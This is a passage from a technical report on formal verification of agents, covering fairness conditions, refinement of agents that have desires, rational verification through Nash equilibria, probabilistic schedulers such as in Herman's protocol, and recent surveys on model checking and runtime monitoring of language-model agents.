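Maude may have returned "true" because the property was checked on the product and not on the abstract agent alone. In the published code, the fairness conditions refer to states of the product, where the abstract agent can do only what the concrete agent does. The claim holds there, provided that "moving" a block from the floor to the floor does not count as a move. The concrete agent's first real move must be C to the floor, and its plan then leads directly to the tower. It could avoid the tower only by never making a real move, which justice excludes because moving C to the floor would remain possible throughout.

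The published definitions also differ from what Maude apparently ran. The printed goal has both B and C directly on A, which the rules for moving blocks prevent. The counterexample reported without fairness, in which the agent cleans for ever, is impossible if nothing makes the floor dirty again. Aştefănoaei later describes a floor that constantly gets dirty, which would allow this counterexample.

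Aştefănoaei uses only justice for BUnity, arguing that choosing one action cannot disable the others. The blocks are a counterexample, since putting B on C disables every move of C. The same work tests justice more soundly on a concrete agent that chooses between an action that always fails and a plan that builds the tower. Without fairness, Maude found an execution in which the agent chooses the failing action forever. With justice for the move that puts the top block on the floor, Maude confirmed that the agent builds the tower.

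Compassion for each move would exclude both cycles, but it would not guarantee the tower. Three blocks have 13 arrangements. Only one step completes the tower, moving C from the floor onto B while B stands on A. The agent can make the same move when all three blocks are on the floor. It can therefore keep visiting the other 12 arrangements for ever, taking every possible step except the one that completes the tower. This satisfies compassion, because every move that is enabled infinitely often occurs infinitely often. Compassion failed to exclude the counter agent's walk between 1 and 2 for the same reason. Guaranteeing the tower for the abstract agent requires fairness towards each individual step, or a plan that removes the wasted moves.

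### Desires that restrict behaviour

In BUnity, the tower appears only as a condition that stops the agent from moving blocks once the tower is built. Li and Smith, in *A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, make the agent's desire part of the model. Their agent consists of a module, which gives its variables and possible actions, and a desire, which is a prioritised list of goals, each a formula of linear temporal logic. The agent follows a path that could lead to the first goal. If no such path is left, it turns to the next goal. When no goal is achievable, it may do anything the module allows, including nothing, which Li and Smith call unmotivated behaviour.

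With a single goal, the desire keeps the executions that satisfy the goal and those in which the agent lost its chance to do so because of its initial state or an input from the environment. It removes executions in which the agent could have satisfied the goal but failed through its own choices.

In one example, an agent drives a car and wants its travel time never to increase. Its current route takes 40 minutes. If the navigator reports 45 minutes for that route and 35 for another, the agent must switch. If it reports 50 minutes for the current route and 45 for the other, no choice satisfies the goal, and whatever the agent does next is unmotivated.

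Such a desire also excludes some executions that a justice condition would exclude. The module allows endless idling, but if the goal is ◇(x = 0) and the agent can reach 0, the desire removes the execution in which x stays at 5. Because the desire selects whole executions, it can also exclude those in which the agent puts off a goal forever. Banning single steps could not do this for the agent that toggled y.

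### When refinement breaks a proved property

Designers refine a module by removing some of its executions. Without a desire, any property that held for all executions still holds afterwards. Li and Smith found that this is no longer true once a desire restricts the agent. In their terms, adding a desire is not monotonic with respect to refinement. In their counterexample, executions s and t begin in the same way and then separate through the agent's own choice. Only s satisfies the goal, so the desire removes t. If the designer now refines the module by removing s, the agent cannot satisfy the goal, and the desire no longer removes t. The refined agent can therefore execute t, which the original agent could not.

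The counter agent shows how this can invalidate a proof. If it has the goal ◇(x = 0) instead of its utility function, every execution that the desire keeps reaches 0. A stronger guard on lowering x could stop the agent from lowering it from 1. Every execution of the new module would also be an execution of the old one, so the new module would be a refinement. But an agent that starts at 3 could no longer reach 0, so its behaviour would be unmotivated from the start, and it might go up to 10 or do nothing.

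The earlier framework in Smith and Winter's *Incremental Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Object-Z* would not have caught this. It lets designers strengthen guards as long as this creates no new deadlock and no new endless sequence of steps without an observable change. The changed counter agent meets both conditions, because it can always move and x can keep changing. Smith and Winter strengthen guards to add a decision rule based on rewards, under which an agent takes charge of a shared task only if it expects at least as much reward per unit of time as from its own task.

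Li and Smith therefore add a proof obligation. Let M₁ be the abstract module and M₂ the concrete one, with corresponding goals. M₂ with its goal refines M₁ with its goal if two conditions hold:

- M₂ refines M₁ when neither has a goal.
- Take any execution of M₂ and a corresponding execution of M₁. If the agent in M₂ has no chance of satisfying its goal from some point on, for reasons outside its control, then the agent in M₁ has no chance from the same point either.

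The changed counter agent violates the second condition at the first state because only the original can still reach 0 from 3. When there are more goals, the designer checks the obligation for one goal at a time.

Utility-based agents have the same problem, because an execution is preferred only relative to the alternatives. Before the guard was strengthened, every preferred execution of the greedy counter agent reached 0. With the strengthened guard, the agent that starts at 3 goes down to 1, then alternates between 1 and 2 forever. A designer who changes the underlying program therefore has to repeat any proof that relied on the agent's preferences.

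The obligation is harder to check than ordinary refinement. Li and Smith consider it generally intractable to compare all executions directly, so they use simulation rules for single steps, but the obligation refers to whole executions. They suggest ways to develop an agent that should satisfy it. A designer can make actions accept more inputs, or improve the agent's decisions, for instance by having it always choose the fastest route. The designer can also add a lower-priority goal, which affects only behaviour that was previously unmotivated. For example, the driving agent could have a second goal of taking the fastest route on offer when the navigator offers nothing faster than its previous route.

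## Several agents and uncertain outcomes

The counter agent has so far been the only process in its system, so justice has only ruled out endless idling. Adding a second process makes justice a stronger assumption.

### A process that ticks for ever

In this example, the restricted counter agent, which moves x only towards 0, runs alongside a process with a single transition, tick. Each tick switches a variable t between 0 and 1 and leaves x and π unchanged. Only one process takes a step at a time. In one sequence of steps, the agent is at the loop test with x = 5 and every later step is a tick.

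This system never idles. The formula □(canAct → ◇acts), which was equivalent to justice when there was only one agent, is true because some diligent step always follows. Yet the execution is unjust, because τ₁ is enabled at every position and never occurs. The earlier argument relied on the assumption that every step that leaves π unchanged is idle, but a tick leaves π unchanged and is not idle.

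Justice now requires each process to eventually move if it stays able to move. Whether the agent meets this condition depends on the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is. A designer can write a lone agent so that it acts whenever it can, but here the agent's design cannot guarantee it a turn. Making the two processes alternate would be enough to satisfy the condition for each.

The proof that x reaches 0 still holds under justice. Like an idle step, a tick preserves the three assertions and the rank, so the ticker adds only three formulas to the proof's original 22.

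The proof fails if the ticker can interfere with the agent. Suppose the agent may enter its loop only when t = 0. Every tick then enables or disables τ₁, so τ₁ is never continuously enabled, and the execution in which only ticks occur is just. Excluding this execution requires compassion, or strong fairness, which Cunha and Barros could omit for a single agent. It also requires a scheduler that stores more information. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a queueing method proposed by Park, in which the scheduler always runs the first process in the queue that can move, then sends it to the back. Park suspected that no method was essentially more efficient, and therefore doubted that strong fairness belonged in the definition of a programming language.

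### The two planned stages

Cunha and Barros intended to add concurrency in two stages. In the first, only one process has a utility function, and the designer knows in advance how all the others behave. They expected to treat this case as a partially observable Markov decision problem, in which the agent doesn't see the whole state, so it works out how probable each state is from its observations and chooses its action accordingly.

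In the second stage, several processes have utility functions, so each agent also has to predict how the others will pursue their own utility. The plan was to use the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, where players play repeatedly without knowing everything about the game, such as the other players' payoffs.

They expected concurrency to make their translation obsolete, because an agent running alongside other processes can no longer be certain of the current state or of what its own instruction will do. The following account of where the translation fails is this report's own analysis.

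- **Results of actions.** The translation gives every transition a single successor. Before the agent's next turn, though, the other processes may have moved any number of times. A Markov decision process needs a probability for each possible result, and the program texts don't supply any.
- **Justice.** The translation enforces justice by removing the idle transition wherever the agent can act. Put the agent that owes a payment beside the ticker. A tick isn't idle, so it stays in the decision process, and the best solution is to tick for ever and collect 0 instead of paying and collecting −1. That execution is unjust, and once it is excluded, the discounted criterion again has nothing to select.
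- **Memory.** The new guards can refer only to the current state, but an agent that sees part of the state generally needs to remember what it saw earlier.

The model has a further problem because a decision criterion selects whole executions, including steps that the agent doesn't control. When the agent is inside the loop with x = 3, lowering x gives a utility of −2, raising it gives −4, and a tick leaves it at −3. The repaired greedy criterion therefore rejects every execution in which a tick occurs at that point, although the agent has done nothing wrong. If the other process could change x freely, the preferred executions would be those in which it happened to help, and a proof about them would be of little use to anyone running the system. With several processes, an agent's preferences have to select among its own strategies without restricting the other processes' steps.

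### Verification when the others have preferences too

One way to leave the other agents' choices open is to count a property as proved only if the agent can secure it whatever the others do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) points out that if a self-driving car had to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill its passenger, its most rational strategy would be to stay locked in the garage.

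Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, ask instead which temporal formulas hold if all the agents act rationally. In the version of the model used below, all agents choose their actions simultaneously in each round, and the actions together determine the next state. There is no scheduler to keep an agent from acting, so an agent is idle only by choice, and the question of justice between processes does not arise.

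A strategy here is a finite state machine that picks the agent's next action in the light of what has happened so far. One strategy for each agent fixes a single execution. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could bring about an execution it prefers by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two questions then replace "does every preferred execution satisfy φ?":

- E-Nash: does some equilibrium produce an execution that satisfies φ?
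- A-Nash: does every equilibrium produce one?

With a single agent, the equilibria are its best strategies. If all agents are indifferent between all executions, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, and the problem becomes ordinary model checking.

In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022), Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues study agents that maximise their mean payoff, the long-run average of their utilities. If the utility eventually settles, this average equals the final utility. Mean payoff therefore extends the look-at-end criterion to executions that never settle, such as the counter agent's walk between 1 and 2, whose average utility is −1.5.

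### Two agents and one counter

Let agents A and B share the variable x, which starts at 2. In each round, both agents act at the same time, each adding −1, 0 or 1 to x. A's utility is −|x|, which is highest at x = 0, and B's is −|x − 4|, which is highest at x = 4. The example is this report's own, but the method is from Gutierrez and colleagues.

The method begins with each agent's punishment value in a state, which is the highest mean payoff the agent can get from there if the others do all they can to keep it low. For A this is −|x|, because B can push x away from 0 in every round and the best A can do is cancel each push. For B it is −|x − 4|.

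Gutierrez and colleagues prove that an execution which eventually repeats a cycle is the outcome of some equilibrium exactly when no agent can, in any round, choose an action that leads to a state where its punishment value exceeds its payoff from the execution. An agent that could do so would profit by deviating. If no agent can, the agents sustain the execution by following it until one of them deviates and then punishing that agent.

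| State after the first round | A's punishment value | B's punishment value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | 0 | −4 |
| x = 1 | −1 | −3 |
| x = 2 | −2 | −2 |
| x = 3 | −3 | −1 |
| x = 4 | −4 | 0 |

A can push down and keep x at 2 or below whatever B does in the first round, so A's payoff in any equilibrium is at least −2. The same is true of B. The two utilities never add up to more than −4, so each agent gets exactly −2. If x ever fell to 1 or 0, A could hold it there and do better than −2, and if it rose to 3 or 4, B could. So x stays at 2 forever, with A pushing down and B pushing up in every round. Therefore □(x = 2) holds in every equilibrium and ◇(x = 0) holds in none, although A alone would reach 0 from any starting point.

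A change to the rules produces several equilibria. Suppose both agents want x at 0, x starts at 5, and it moves only when both push in the same direction. It is an equilibrium for both to push down until x = 0 and then stop, but it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing for ever, because neither can move x alone. The answer to E-Nash for ◇(x = 0) is therefore yes, and the answer to A-Nash is no. The model has no justice condition to exclude the second equilibrium, in which the agents idle for ever in a state that both dislike. Gutierrez and colleagues also show how to look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or with the highest payoff for the worst-off agent. Either search would find the equilibrium that ends at 0.

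A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that the threatening agent would be foolish to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points it never does reach. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) uses this notion for systems with random steps and a fixed number of rounds. Such a system always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and one can find it by working backwards from the last round.

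### What rational verification costs

Checking a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) against an ordinary system takes an amount of memory that is polynomial in the size of the problem (the class PSPACE). If the agents' goals are themselves LTL formulas, E-Nash is complete for 2EXPTIME, which means that in the worst case the running time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Gutierrez and colleagues call this a key barrier to wider use and look for cheaper cases. One of them is GR(1), a class of formulas of the form

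(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ).

A designer can put fairness assumptions on the left side, for example that the other agents act infinitely often, and put what the agent should then achieve infinitely often on the right side.

| Agents' preferences | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTL goals | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) goals | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
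| GR(1) goals | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

Checking an LTL property of agents that maximise mean payoff is therefore in the same complexity class as checking it when the agents have no preferences. The algorithm computes the punishment values, guesses a minimum payoff for each agent, and deletes every step at which some agent could deviate and get more than its minimum. It then searches the remaining steps for an execution that satisfies the formula and gives each agent at least its minimum payoff. If the agents have LTL goals instead, checking whether the others can punish an agent requires solving a game over an LTL formula, which is 2EXPTIME-complete even for two players.

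Combining the two kinds of preference brings back the higher complexity. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) covers agents that put an LTL goal first and use mean payoff only to break ties. Its method for a stricter notion of equilibrium is again in 2EXPTIME.

The results in the table assume that every agent sees the whole state. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable when agents have imperfect information. This is discouraging for the second stage of the Portuguese project, because uncertainty about the state was one of the two difficulties it was meant to address. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, covers a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agents' actions have random results.

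### Probability instead of fairness

A designer who doesn't want to assume a fair scheduler can assume a random one. Suppose a coin toss decides at every step whether the counter agent or the ticker moves. The execution in which only ticks occur is still possible, but its probability is 0, so x reaches 0 with probability 1. The designer can also estimate how long this takes, which a justice condition doesn't allow. From x = 10 the agent needs 20 steps of its own, so x reaches 0 after an average of 40 total steps.

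Such a coin produces a just execution with probability 1, so any property that holds in all just executions also holds with probability 1 under the random scheduler. The converse is false. If the counter agent has no utility function and a coin chooses between raising and lowering x whenever both are possible, x reaches 0 with probability 1, after an average of 75 moves from x = 5. But an execution in which x alternates between 1 and 2 forever is also just.

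The difference is harder to see when some steps are random and the scheduler can react to them. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems (Technical Report)* (Lengál, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring hold tokens and the ring should end up with exactly one token. When the scheduler picks a process with a token, the process keeps it or passes it clockwise, each with probability ½. Two tokens that meet merge into one. If the order of moves is random, the ring eventually has one token with probability 1.

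A fair scheduler can prevent this by keeping the tokens from ever meeting. Suppose there are three processes and two tokens. The scheduler repeatedly picks the holder of the token that has a free place ahead of it until that token moves. It then does the same with the other token, which now has a free place ahead. With probability 1, each token eventually moves, so every process gets infinitely many turns.

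This scheduler is not fair in every execution, since a token could in principle stay put for ever. A modified scheduler fixes this by allowing at most i + 10 picks per token in round i. If a token has still not moved, the scheduler picks the processes in turn from then on, so every execution is fair. According to a calculation made for this report, the chance that this switch ever happens is at most 1/512, so the ring keeps its two tokens for ever with a probability of at least 99.8%.

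Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness rules out both schedulers, because it sets some limit k on how long a process may wait. There is always a chance that the first token stays put for k picks. The scheduler must then pick the other holder, whose token may run into the first. Because this chance keeps recurring, the tokens merge with probability 1. Finitary and ordinary fairness are interchangeable for finite systems without random steps, but they lead to opposite conclusions for Herman's ring of three. Lengál and colleagues built a tool that gives each process a counter to detect when it has waited too long. The tool proved automatically that the protocol works for rings of every size.

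Luca de Alfaro's *From Fairness to Chance* (1999) proposed defining fairness in terms of probability. In essence, the scheduler gives each alternative at least some minimum probability, whose value need not be known. This is a weaker assumption than known probabilities, but it is still enough for Herman's ring, because such a scheduler can't keep picking one process until a particular result occurs.

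Lengál and colleagues prove that exact probabilities do not matter if only finitely many states are reachable from each starting state, because it is then enough to know which steps have a probability above 0. But for processes that can multiply without limit, *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* (2014) shows that a small change in the probabilities can alter what fairness guarantees. For programs with infinitely many states, *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) proves that deciding whether a program terminates with probability 1 under every fair scheduler is highly undecidable, mainly because fair termination is already that hard without probability.

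A random scheduler is a reasonable assumption if the order of moves is unrelated to the results of random steps, but a poor one if other agents influence the order and gain from doing so. *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2008) studies players who adjust their behaviour one at a time, and finds that a result about random order no longer holds when an adversary chooses the order and may ignore some players altogether.

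### Agents built on language models

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on large language models. It adds that the randomness of these models breaks the assumptions of classical model checking, and describes a logic that replaces "in every execution" with "with probability at least p".

Another survey, *SoK* (2026), considers it impractical for now to verify in advance a whole system that contains a language model, and turns to monitors that check the system while it runs. Like any finite test, a monitor can never show that an agent has violated a liveness property. Adding a deadline replaces the liveness property with a safety property, whose violation a monitor can detect. One of the survey's examples requires an alarm to go off within k steps.

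Liveness can be checked in advance if the model first writes a plan that another program then carries out. *CaMeLoT* (2026) tests this with an agent that does the work of a junior security analyst. The experiment used one workflow, a fixed safe plan with handwritten unsafe variants, and seven properties in a temporal logic that covers all branches of a plan. One liveness property requires that the agent eventually isolates the affected machine, and another that every ticket it opens is eventually resolved or passed on. Handwritten variants can test whether the checker recognises a violation, but not how often a language model would write an unsafe plan.

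The workflow also requires a person's approval before the agent isolates a machine. A plan can guarantee that the agent asks, but concluding that the machine is eventually isolated requires assuming that somebody answers and agrees. Van Glabbeek's example of Alice and her telephone illustrates why that assumption may not hold.

Language models can also help with the proofs. *TLA-Verus* (2026) uses language-model agents to generate and solve the proof obligations of temporal properties. Its fairness assumptions exclude executions in which nothing happens or irrelevant events repeat forever. The counter agent had both problems, first with the idle transition and then with the ticker.

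Work on several such agents at once is less advanced. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that no known work uses model checking to establish whether negotiating language-model agents follow their protocol. For speed, the paper's own software checks individual messages against fixed rules during the negotiation instead of proving properties of all possible executions.
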